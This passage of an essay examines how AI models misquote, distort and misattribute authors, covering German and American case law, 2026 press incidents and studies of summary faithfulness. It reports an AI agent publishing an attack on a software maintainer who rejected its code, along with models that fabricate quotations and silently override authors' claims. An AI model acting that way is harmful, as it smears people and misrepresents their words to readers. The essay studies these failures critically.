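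Masson lost in the end. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the second of two juries found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but found that Malcolm had not been reckless enough for libel.

### Böll as a witness against himself

In November 1974, terrorists murdered the president of the Berlin Court of Appeal. A television commentator blamed intellectuals for creating the conditions for such violence and named only Böll. The commentator said Böll had called the constitutional state a "dungheap", had seen in it only rotting power that defended itself with "ratlike rage", and had accused it of hunting the terrorists without mercy. Böll sued. An appeal court awarded him 40,000 marks, but the Federal Court of Justice overturned the award. It accepted that Böll had never said "dungheap", but thought the other two quotations were defensible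 readings of an ambiguous speech and article.

The Federal Constitutional Court set that judgment aside in June 1980. It reasoned that a critic presents a quotation as fact, whereas an opinion is open to disagreement. By quoting, the critic uses the person criticized as a witness against himself, which is why the court called quotation "a particularly sharp weapon". If the quotation is wrong, Böll becomes a witness for a case he never supported. The American judges similarly observed in *Masson* that people readily believe damaging statements that a speaker seems to make about himself.

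The court based its ruling on the general right of personality, the same constitutional right that GEMA later invoked for its songwriters. It also rejected the defensible-reading test, because the test lets an average listener decide what the speaker's words mean. A critic who wants to present one reading of an ambiguous remark must make clear that it is an interpretation. The court did not think this would hamper anybody's freedom of speech, since the commentator could have done it "without effort or loss of time".

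On the same day, the court decided a case brought by Erhard Eppler, who led the Social Democrats in the state of Baden-Württemberg. The rival Christian Democrats had claimed in a model speech for their campaigners that Eppler wanted to test the economy's resilience. Eppler denied ever having said so. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980* (1980), the Federal Constitutional Court found that the remark did not defame him.

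They nevertheless held that a false attribution can violate a person's rights without defaming anyone. People are entitled to decide how they present themselves to the public, and attributing to them a statement they never made can interfere with this. The test is how they see themselves, not how a judge or the public sees them.

Eppler still lost because the lower court could not establish whether he had made the remark, and the burden of proof was on him. The Constitutional Court thought this was fair because the Christian Democrats had to specify when, how and to whom he had allegedly said it, and they had done so.

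A right that depends on a person's self-image could easily let them veto unwelcome reports. A later case shows how German judges limit this right. In 2007, a former television newsreader presented her book about the family at a press conference. The *Hamburger Abendblatt* reported, without quotation marks, that she had found much in the Third Reich very bad but some things very good, such as its esteem for mothers. An appeal court considered her remarks ambiguous and awarded her €25,000.

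Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) reversed this in its *Urteil vom 21.06.2011* (2011). It confirmed that the right covers distorted reports in indirect speech as well as misquotations. It also confirmed that the standard is what the speaker expressed, which may differ from what she later wishes she had expressed. Judged by her choice of words, the context and her evident aim, her remarks allowed only the newspaper's reading.

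### One altered sentence in two courts

The table lists four versions of Lind's sentence that a newspaper might print after consulting a chatbot. The outcomes are estimates because no court has considered these exact facts.

| What the newspaper prints | Under *Masson* | Under *Böll* and *Eppler* |
|---|---|---|
| "… though I would not expect that in warmer water." | Not false; "that" for "this" changes nothing | Probably no claim, since the sense is intact |
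| "… and I would expect this in warmer water." | False, but Lind must also show that it is defamatory | Probably a violation, even if nobody thinks less of her |
| "In the two lakes I studied, the trout returned after the dam came down." | False only if the missing warning is material, and she must show defamation | A violation if the cut makes her seem to have expressed a more general view |
| Lind says that trout cannot return in warm water. (No quotation marks) | More latitude for interpretation if her text is ambiguous | The same standard as for a quotation; the newspaper must mark its own reading |

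The two approaches differ most clearly on the second version. It reverses Lind's prediction, so she easily meets the *Masson* test for falsity. But an ordinary reader is unlikely to despise an ecologist for being hopeful about trout, so she would have to show that the sentence injures her in her profession. If the judge treated her as a public figure, she would also have to show that the newspaper knew the quotation was false or seriously doubted it. If the newspaper simply believed its chatbot, it could say it had no such doubts.

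In Germany, she could argue that she presents herself as a scientist who doesn't go beyond her data, and that the sentence portrays her as someone who does. Proving that she never wrote the sentence would be easier for her than for Eppler, because the paper is in print.

The *GEMA* judgment makes Lind's success less certain. The Munich court left distortions of an author's own work to copyright law and gave people's professional lives only weak protection. But ChatGPT had presented the songwriters' lyrics as songs, not as their opinions. Böll's case is closer to Lind's. The disputed quotations came from a speech and a magazine article, which are also works, yet the Constitutional Court did not require him to rely on copyright law.

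### Three false quotations in 2026

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica reported on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain widely used plotting software. He had rejected a code change from an account that appeared to be an AI agent, and the account had then published an attack on him. The site quoted him as writing that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that this sentence isn't in the blog post the site cited.

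Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations because it couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI programs. The reporter, Benj Edwards, later gave a different explanation, which Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* prints in full. He had asked an experimental tool based on Anthropic's Claude Code to extract verbatim passages from the post, which described harassment, but the tool refused. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and got a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. He was ill and in a hurry, and didn't compare his notes with the post.

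So ChatGPT had the whole source in its context, and the quotations were still false. It is less clear who turned the text into quotations. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) blames "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", whereas Edwards describes a paraphrase. If he is right, the model may have restated Shambaugh fairly, and the quotation marks may have come from Edwards's notes. Ars Technica withdrew the article and apologized to Shambaugh. Daring Fireball's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Benj Edwards* (2026) relays the news that the site dismissed Edwards.

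Shambaugh would probably lose a libel claim under *Masson*, because the invented sentences are bland and he really does worry about agents that nobody can trace to an owner. He still objected. One of the false quotations warned that inaccurate content can become part of a lasting public record, and he pointed out that the quotation itself had now become part of that record.

In the second case, the AI tool produced the quotation. On 14 April, the *New York Times* reported that Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, had called politicians who changed parties "turncoats" in a March speech. The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. Willison (2026) reproduces the editors' note, which describes the remark as an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views "that A.I.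 rendered as a quotation" and adds that the reporter should have checked it. The corrected article instead quotes an April speech in which he did not call these politicians turncoats.

The summary may have been a fair account of what Poilievre thinks, but it was wrong to put it in quotation marks, because that made it a claim about the words he used on a particular occasion. "Turncoat" is an insult, and a politician may choose his insults carefully. The Constitutional Court objected to the same thing in Böll's case, where the commentator had presented an interpretation as a quotation.

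The third case is Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and reality published in May. A few days later, the *New York Times* reported that it contained invented and misattributed quotations. The book attributes to the technology journalist Kara Swisher a comparison of advanced language models to a mirror, but FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026) reports her reply that she "never said that". Another person told the *New York Times* (2026) that the sentence attributed to them would be an acceptable description of their work without the quotation marks, but that, to their knowledge, they had never used the phrase.

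Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, counts 26 quotations that failed checking. He had used AI to organize his research, summarize documents and refine the language, and he says that it "fixed" some quotations. This is plausible, because a model told to polish a chapter may reword the quotations along with everything else unless its instructions protect them. But this could explain only the altered quotations. Any fabricated ones must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the summaries.

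His account also helps explain why some errors survived five rounds of editing, with more than 4,000 tracked changes. Dead links and false reference numbers were easy to catch, but editors missed some of the errors that read smoothly. Rosenbaum takes responsibility for them. But in the same article, he asks ChatGPT for OpenAI's position on truth and prints the reply in quotation marks, credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". Those are presumably the chatbot's exact words, but they are not a statement by the company.

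### How often models misquote

These incidents became news because somebody noticed them, so they don't show how common false quotations are. The BBC measured this in a study published in February 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, which normally blocked them, asked them questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025). BBC journalists who knew the subjects then reviewed the answers.

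The study found that 13% of the quotations credited to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article the assistant cited. Perplexity, for example, misquoted a statement from the family of the singer Liam Payne after his death. Just over half of the answers had a significant problem of some kind.

An error rate of 13% is very high for something that readers take to be exact. If the errors were independent, an answer with five quotations would contain at least one faulty quotation about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The figure may be too low, because it counts only altered or absent quotations and so misses those that use real words but cut them misleadingly. On the other hand, it doesn't distinguish a changed comma from an invented sentence, and the reviewers worked for the organization whose articles they were defending.

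The assistants in the study are also about two years old, and their developers have replaced the underlying models several times, so current models very likely do better. The broadcasters' study of October 2025 is newer but already out of date.

The BBC's rate also applies only to assistants that could search for the article. Quoting from memory should be harder, as the partly invented lyrics in the *GEMA* case suggest. Quoting from a document the user has pasted in should be easier if the user asks for exact words, which Edwards apparently did not do with ChatGPT. A good test would ask one model to quote the same passages from memory and from a pasted document, then count the exact matches. It should include obscure authors like Lind as well as famous speeches.

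### Why a machine can check this

A quotation either has the same words as its source or it doesn't, so a simple program can count exact matches by comparing the two texts. It can find that "Dams kill trout" isn't in Lind's paper without understanding the subject. Deciding whether "Lind shows that removing dams brings trout back" is a fair summary requires judging how much can be concluded from two lakes, and competent people may disagree about that.

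Such a program would catch fabricated and altered quotations, the two kinds in the BBC's 13%. It would miss the ecologist's line that Lind quotes to disagree with, because those words are in Lind's paper. It would also miss the sentence that stops before her warning, and it would raise some false alarms, for instance over an honest translation. A person or a second model would have to review those cases, but that is far less work than checking every quotation by hand.

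The program also needs a source to check the quotation against. If a chatbot quotes Lind without naming a paper, anyone trying to disprove the quotation would have to search everything she has written or said, and still couldn't be certain that she never said it. Eppler faced the same difficulty in 1980. The Constitutional Court required the people who quoted him to specify the occasion, so that he had something to refute. A model can do this for Lind by giving the paper and page with every quotation. If it can't, it should leave out the quotation marks, as White advised reporters to do.

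## Paraphrase and summary: keeping the author's meaning

A false report of what a source says is still false without quotation marks. In January 2026, a lawyer in Delaware learned that his opponents had found invented quotations in a brief he had filed with the state's Court of Chancery. The next day he admitted that he had used generative AI to revise the brief without checking the result, and he filed a correction. The judge, Will (2026), writes in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the lawyer had deleted the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements.

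One of them concerned *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real case from 2002. Even after the correction, the brief cited it for the principle that fiduciaries (people, such as company directors, who must act in someone else's interest) nearly always share a financial stake with the companies they serve. Will found no such idea in *Perconti*, which is about using company money for personal benefit.

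The lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had used an AI search tool to draft and condense arguments. He at first insisted that the cases he cited were real and supported his arguments. Will ordered him to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the faulty propositions, and whether he had read the judgments himself before filing the correction. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer eventually had to pay $2,500 himself.

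The corrected brief contained no quotations, so it complied with any duty that covers only exact words. A program that checks quotations against their sources would have had nothing to check, and a reader who doubted the brief's account of *Perconti* would have had to read the judgment instead of searching it for a phrase. A language model could comply just as easily by never using quotation marks. If authors have a claim to accurate reports, that claim has to cover their meaning too. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites an American federal appeals court that described false quotations and false statements of law as common forms of the same problem.

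Deleting the quotation marks is sometimes the right correction, as it may have been for the "turncoats" sentence about Poilievre. But somebody has to open the source to find out, and the Delaware lawyer apparently had not.

### Six kinds of distortion

A paraphrase or summary distorts its source if it leads readers to think the author claimed, doubted or stressed something the author did not. Lind wrote, "In the two lakes I studied, the trout returned after the dam came down, though I would not expect this in warmer water." A paraphrase or summary of this sentence can distort it in at least six ways.

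| Kind | What goes wrong | Distorted account of Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The report reverses something in the source | "Lind expects trout to return in warmer water too." |
| Addition | The report credits the author with a claim that is not in the source | "Lind found that trout returned to two lakes because the water ran cleaner without the dam." |
| Lost hedge | A doubt or guess becomes a firm claim | "Lind found that trout do not return in warmer water." |
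| Widened scope | A claim about some cases becomes a claim about more | "Lind found that trout return to lakes when dams come down." |
| Changed stance or emphasis | The author's attitude changes, or a minor point becomes the main one | "Lind warns that removing dams may not help trout in warm water, although they did return to two lakes." |
| Omission | Something the author thought essential is missing | "Trout returned to Lind's two lakes after the dam came down." |

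One sentence can contain several of these faults. "Lind shows that removing dams brings trout back" widens the scope and omits the warning. It also adds a cause, since Lind wrote only that the trout returned *after* the dam came down. Naming the faults separately helps because they need different fixes. For example, restoring "two lakes" corrects the scope but leaves the added causal claim in place.

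Changed emphasis is the hardest to prove. Both facts in the example come from Lind, but she put the finding in her main clause and the doubt in a clause beginning with "though". The report does the reverse, so readers would think her paper was about failure. A town council with a dam in a warm valley might still want the doubt first, and a model can do this honestly by writing "On warmer water, which Lind did not study, she is doubtful." The council can then see that the doubt comes first because of its question, not because Lind emphasized it.

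A writer can test an omission by putting the missing detail back and checking whether a reasonable reader would now take the author to be claiming something different. Restoring the names of the lakes changes nothing, but restoring the doubt about warmer water shows that what looked like encouragement was limited evidence. Authors also signal what they consider essential, as Lind did by putting her warning in the same sentence as her finding.

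The need to be brief rarely justifies leaving out the limits an author put on a claim. For example, "Trout returned to two lakes after a dam removal; Lind doubts warmer ones would follow" keeps both limits in 15 words, compared with 23 in the original.

Early research on automatic summarization used a simpler division. In their 2020 paper on faithfulness and factuality, Maynez and colleagues called an error intrinsic if the model misused information from the source, and extrinsic if it added information not in the source. If a summary said that trout returned to warm water but not to Lind's two lakes, that would be an intrinsic error. The invented explanation about cleaner water would be an extrinsic one. This division covers only errors in what the model wrote, so it misses omissions, as do many later measures.

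### Scoring a summary claim by claim

A common way to measure faithfulness is to split the summary into single claims and check each one against the source. The source supports a claim if it entails it, meaning that the claim must be true if everything in the source is. The score is the share of supported claims:

score = number of supported claims ÷ number of claims in the summary

Take this summary: "Mara Lind studied two lakes. A dam came down, and trout returned. Her study shows that removing dams brings trout back."

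| Claim | Does Lind's sentence entail it? |
|---|---|
| Lind studied two lakes. | Yes |
| A dam came down. | Yes |
| Trout returned after the dam came down. | Yes |
| Lind's study shows that removing dams brings trout back. | No |

Three of the four claims are supported, so the score is 75%. The method identifies the unsupported claim, which an overall impression of the summary would not do. It also lets a checker judge short statements instead of a whole paragraph. Developers can automate this, although automated judges also make mistakes.

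If the model deletes its last sentence, the score rises to 3 out of 3, or 100%, although the summary still lacks Lind's warning. The score also doesn't depend on the order or emphasis of the claims, so a summary that opens with her doubt and mentions the returning trout as an afterthought gets the same 100% as one that follows her order.

Padding can also inflate the score. If the model keeps its false conclusion but adds six true but trivial claims, such as that Lind is an ecologist and wrote a paper, 9 of 10 claims are supported and the score is 90%, even though the false conclusion misleads the council as much as before.

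One way to detect omissions is to split the source into claims too and measure coverage, the share of those claims that appear in the summary. Lind's sentence makes four claims: she studied two lakes, a dam came down, the trout returned, and she would not expect this in warmer water. The shortened summary covers three of them, or 75%. But the missing claim matters more than the others, and if it counted for half the total, coverage would be only 50%. Whoever chooses the weights has to decide what the author thought essential, which would be easy for Lind but much harder for a stranger reading a 40-page paper.

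Researchers also have to choose what to check the claims against. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human summaries with those of five models and measures faithfulness separately from factuality. People and an automated judge rate faithfulness, while tools such as FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore measure factuality. FActScore and SAFE check claims against outside material such as Wikipedia or search results, so they could approve a summary that credits Lind with a true statement about trout that she never made.

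Other tests score each summary as a whole. In a ranking of models published by the company Vectara, an automated detector gives each summary a single score, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The result is a share of summaries, which isn't comparable to a share of claims. If a model gets 2% of its claims wrong and writes ten claims in each summary, about 18% of its summaries contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). A company could quote either figure for the same model.

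### Overgeneralized science

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, set out to count summaries like the claim that removing dams brings trout back. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarized 100 full medical articles.

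Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of generalization in the texts' statements of results. A generic drops the numbers and refers to a whole category, as in "trout return after dam removal". A present-tense claim turns what happened in one sample ("returned") into something that holds now ("return"). An action-guiding claim turns a finding into advice, such as "councils should remove dams". They counted a summary as an overgeneralization if it contained any of these and the original did not. They were testing faithfulness to the original text, so they did not ask whether the broader claim was true.

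Across all models, the odds that a summary of an abstract contained a generalized conclusion were twice those for the original. Models differed much more than this average suggests. The table shows results from March 2025 for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already contained a generalized conclusion.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
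| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

With a plain request, ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 41% and 40%. None of the three Claude versions differed significantly from the original abstracts, partly because there were few texts for each model.

The abstract of a diabetes trial reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo, and added "safe," which was not in the trial's conclusion. A doctor might well miss these changes because the sentence sounds like an ordinary medical summary.

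The percentages count how many texts contain a broad conclusion, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For Claude 2, one of the older models, broad conclusions were no more common in the summaries than in the abstracts. But it had changed the author's conclusion in 23 of its 200 summaries, widening a narrow conclusion in 10 and narrowing a broad one in 13.

#### Asking for accuracy

The most surprising result is in the last column of the table. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalized conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's rate rose from 46% to 87%, and only Claude improved.

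They suggest a comparison with people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but admit they haven't tested it. A more ordinary explanation seems at least as likely. "Trout return after dam removal" doesn't look inaccurate, so an instruction to avoid inaccuracies gives a model no reason to keep "two lakes". The request may also make the model write in a more formal and conclusive style.

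If so, naming the fault should work better than asking for accuracy in general. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software draws an improbable token, also seemed to help. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. People who use a chatbot's website usually can't change this setting.

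Newer models mostly did worse than older ones, which Peters and Chin-Yee attribute partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer, which may be confident, widely useful answers rather than ones full of conditions. ChatGPT-4.5 generalized less than the other new models in their comparison, except Claude. They note that it was a research preview, but a single model is weak evidence.

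#### Models against human experts

Scientists and journalists exaggerate findings too, so models should be compared with human summarizers. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarize new research for other doctors. The experts' summaries did not contain significantly more generalized conclusions than the articles. The odds that a summary contained generalized conclusions were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

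The figure of 4.85 is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that models generalized five times as often. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If, for example, 40% of the experts' summaries contained a generalized conclusion, their odds would be 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 3.2, which means roughly 76% of the models' summaries would contain one. That would be nearly twice the experts' rate, which is still a large difference.

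The comparison also covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT's versions of GPT-4 and 4o, and DeepSeek. It left out Claude, which had done best on the abstracts, so it can't show that the best models of early 2025 were worse than experts. The human summaries were also unusually strong, because specialists wrote them for other specialists. A university press officer has more reason to exaggerate, and Lind might prefer a careful model's summary to her own university's press release.

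### The broadcasters' study of news answers

In October 2025, the EBU and the BBC published one of the largest studies of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Broadcasters working in 14 languages put 30 core questions to four assistants. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to heise's *European Broadcasting Union*.

Of the answers, 31% had significant problems with sourcing, 20% with accuracy and 14% with missing context. These figures overlap because an answer could have more than one type of problem. Google's Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, but each of the other assistants had them in under 25%, so the overall sourcing figure doesn't represent any single assistant very well.

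Some of the faults distort an outlet's meaning. Asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Perplexity claimed that the German news programme *Tagesschau* had called the Hungarian prime minister's rule authoritarian and illiberal. The cited source did not contain this political judgment, which Perplexity had added and attributed to a public broadcaster. Other faults don't misreport anyone. In May 2025, after Pope Francis had died, three assistants still named him as head of the Catholic Church. The 45% figure is therefore too high an estimate of how often assistants distort what a journalist wrote.

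A survey that heise cites suggests that misreports hurt the people whose work they describe. In it, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news outlet less if an AI answer based on its work contained errors. People don't always react the way they predict in surveys, but if even a fraction of these adults did, *Tagesschau* would lose some of their trust because of an error Perplexity made.

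The assistants seemed to be getting better. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier study to 37% in the new one, presumably counting only the BBC's part of it. Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite trend among newer models, but they measured different faults. A model can easily become better at finding current news and also more prone to sweeping conclusions.

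### When a model rewrites a person's own text

Authors can also distort their own work when they use a model to edit it. Suppose Lind, whose first language isn't English, asks a chatbot to polish her draft, and it changes "I would not expect this" to "this does not occur". If she doesn't notice, the stronger claim goes into the published paper, and even faithful summaries can repeat it.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested this with 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and then revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from general improvement to correcting only the grammar. This let them compare each model's revision with the student's own.

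The study used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and all in much the same direction. The models did this to a lesser degree even when told to make minimal edits or fix the grammar.

In one of their examples, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the hedge "perhaps". The edit reverses the student's comparison but keeps the conclusion that America isn't ready, so the argument no longer makes sense. It also adds a claim that the country should wait until it can use the cars efficiently.

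Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed a student's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a rate. They mostly counted words. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 31–56% fewer pronouns and 40–87% more adjectives. These counts show heavy rewriting but not whether the meaning changed, since a good paraphrase also changes the words.

They also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some of them with GPT-4o mini available. Among those who let the model write much of their essay, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without a model. These users felt their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else. The model may not have caused all of the neutrality, because the researchers assigned access at random but participants decided how much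 to use it. People without a strong opinion may have been happier to let the model write, a problem the editing experiment doesn't have.

#### The same measure, two conclusions

Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, reaches a milder conclusion about newer models. In March 2026, he had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories under three instructions, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. He measured 13 features of style, such as contractions and first-person pronouns. All three models shifted all 13 in the same direction, toward more polished and less personal prose. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32% but didn't reverse them.

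Van Nuenen thinks the rewrites mostly kept the content. He measured the similarity between the embeddings of each story and its rewrite, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way. GPT-5.4's rewrites averaged 0.90, Claude's 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84. Two random stories scored only 0.22.

He used the same small embedding model that Abdulhai and colleagues used for their main comparison. They treat the distance between original and revision as a sign that the meaning changed, while he treats the closeness as a sign that it survived. Both can be partly right, because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. A story about a divorce is still about a divorce after a model tidies it up. But removing one "perhaps" barely changes the embedding, and a sentence and its negation often have similar embeddings. A similarity of 0.90 is therefore good evidence that the subject is intact, but only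 weak evidence that the author's doubts are. Comparing the originals and rewrites claim by claim would give better evidence of whether the meaning survived.

Van Nuenen's own results suggest that the rewrites lost some meaning. They contained fewer words like "because" and more abstract interpretation, so the narrators explained less of their reasoning. He also noticed that telling the models to preserve the voice did more to stop them from adding things than from removing things. If this holds for scientific writing, such an instruction may not protect hedges well, because models usually damage a hedge by removing it.

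Models don't all remove hedges, though. *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026) examined how AI polishing changes essays by students writing in a second language. Gemini 1.5 halved the frequency of hedges, from 7.97 to 3.98 on the study's scale, but it also cut the words that students used to sound more certain. DeepSeek v3.2 raised hedges slightly, to 8.68. Adding a hedge also distorts the author's meaning. If Lind is sure that the trout came back, "the trout may have returned" makes her sound less certain than she is.

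### When the model disagrees with the source

Some distortions may occur when a model tries to correct an author's apparent mistake. If its training text contains many reports of trout returning in warm water, the model may treat Lind's doubt as an error and omit or correct it without telling the reader. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies such overrides and attributes them to alignment training, the stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

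The test asks a model to summarize a document in one sentence, then compares the summary with the document, whether or not the document is true. In one version, the model must first reason about what the document claims. In another, it is instructed to report only what the document states and add no knowledge or judgment of its own. This instruction is much more specific than asking for no inaccuracies, because it makes clear that the summary should match the document even where the document is wrong.

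Silently correcting an author's claim in a summary is especially unfair to critics and dissenters. A model assigns the lowest probability to claims that go against the majority view, so if it favors probable claims, it will make dissenters seem to agree with the majority. It also keeps readers from learning that anyone disagrees. The model can avoid this by reporting the author's view first and correcting it separately: "Lind would not expect trout to return in warmer water, but later studies found that they did."

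*Emergent Unfaithfulness* dates from October 2026, but it tested older models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The newest models in any of the experiments described here are those van Nuenen tested, from early 2026. None of the experiments covers a model released in the second half of 2026, so their error rates should not be applied to such models. The faults themselves may persist even if the rates change, because dropped conditions and altered claims appear in models from several companies over about two years.

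### Whether raters are stricter with machines

People who defend AI summaries can object that experts judge these summaries more strictly than human work. The broadcasters' study is open to this objection because the journalists knew they were rating AI answers, many of which concerned their own outlets, and they did not rate human answers to the same questions. By the same criteria, they would surely have found missing context in some of their colleagues' news briefs. The result also depends heavily on how serious a problem must be to count. Including minor problems raises the share of faulty answers from 45% to 81%.

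Peters and Chin-Yee are in a stronger position, because they applied the same definitions to the abstracts, the experts' summaries and the models' summaries. A rater also has little room for prejudice in judging whether a sentence is in the past or present tense. But the standard they applied to all three is strict. One example they give of an overgeneralization is a DeepSeek summary saying the study "concluded that bariatric surgery is associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, where the abstract had "was associated". Many editors would make that change themselves, and the surgeons who wrote the abstract would probably not object. Some of the 89% for LLaMA must be changes this small.

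Peters and Chin-Yee cite an earlier study of clinical texts that found summaries by versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 preferable to human ones in completeness and correctness. This doesn't necessarily conflict with their own results. Those versions were adapted to the task, and a summary can include more of the important facts than a doctor's while still turning "was superior to placebo over 26 weeks" into "works".

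A different definition of distortion for machines is hard to justify. If "Lind shows that removing dams brings trout back" misrepresents her when a chatbot writes it, it also misrepresents her in a newspaper. The case for tolerating fewer such errors from a model is stronger. A careless reporter misreports the few papers he covers, but a model that habitually leaves out the conditions on a finding does so for every author whose work people ask about, often in private conversations that no author can see or correct.

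A fairer experiment would mix summaries by people and models, hide who wrote which, and ask the original authors to mark every place where their meaning had changed. Unlike outside raters, the authors would know whether a missing clause was essential or a change of tense mattered. They would also be biased, since few people think a short summary does justice to their work, but the bias would apply equally to both kinds of summary.

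## Attribution and citation: naming the right author and the right source

A model that credits Lind's finding to another scientist gives both scientists a reason to complain. In *The New Art Forgers*, the legal scholar Geddes names the two complaints. Misattribution of authorship puts a person's name on something they didn't make, and non-attribution of source uses a person's work without naming them. Her examples come from visual art. In 2023, the New York artist Tomer Hanuka found 400 AI-generated images in his style for sale under his name. The illustrator Kim Jung Gi died in October 2022, and three days later a developer released a model that imitates his drawings. Kim's admirers may mistake its pictures for his work, and people who have never heard of Kim may think the style began with the developer, who asked to be credited for the model.

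The two complaints call for opposite remedies, because Hanuka wants his name removed and Lind wants hers added. Training a model to name authors more often would probably produce more wrong names along with the right ones. Training it never to name anyone would end misattribution, but it would also leave Lind and everyone else uncredited.

Geddes would require AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, but she doesn't think artists should own a style or have to credit every influence. With that disclosure, Lind could find out whether a company had used her paper, though neither she nor a reader could tell whether a particular sentence about trout came from it.

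### Ideas that reach a writer without a name

Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, describe a scholar who asks ChatGPT to help with a half-formed argument and gets back a good paragraph. The paragraph closely follows an obscure, fictional 1975 paper by Smith. The scholar has never heard of Smith, and ChatGPT doesn't mention her, so the published essay doesn't credit her.

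In ordinary plagiarism, the plagiarist gets unearned credit and the original author loses credit. The scholar can avoid taking undeserved credit by disclosing the use of ChatGPT, but even complete disclosure doesn't give Smith credit. Omitting Smith's name also harms readers. Suppose García found a mistake in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller repaired it in 1981. Without Smith's name, nobody reading the essay will find García's or Müller's work. Similarly, someone who reads that trout return after dam removals, with no mention of Lind, has no paper to look up and could miss Lind's warning about warmer water.

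Whether a model can credit Lind depends mostly on how her finding got into the answer.

| Route | Can the model credit Lind? |
|---|---|
| The user pastes in her paper | Yes, because her name is in the context |
| A search fetches a page about her finding | Yes, if the page names her |
| The finding comes from the model's training | Often not, because the parameters keep no record of which text contributed what |

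Even in the last case, it matters how well known the work is. Earp and colleagues compare Smith's paper with the Bible, which appears so often in training data that a model can quote it, and with a well-known paper in a small field, which probably did shape an answer that resembles it. A single obscure paper has a much weaker connection to any particular output. The model might have produced Smith's idea even if she had never written it down, in which case it is hard to say that she has lost anything. The surest test would be to train the model again without her paper, but that is too expensive to be practical.

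A model can always avoid crediting the wrong person by naming no one. If it isn't sure who counted the trout, it can write that an ecologist reported their return. But when it answers from memory, it can't always avoid leaving a source uncredited. It can search afterwards for people who have published the same idea, much as Earp and colleagues suggest that scholars do with AI-written passages. The search may find Lind, and crediting her would be fair if she published the idea first, but the match wouldn't prove that the model's sentence came from her.

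### False attribution in Britain

In British law, section 84 of the CDPA gives everyone, including people who have never written anything, the right not to be falsely named as the author of a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work. A claimant doesn't have to prove harm to honour or reputation.

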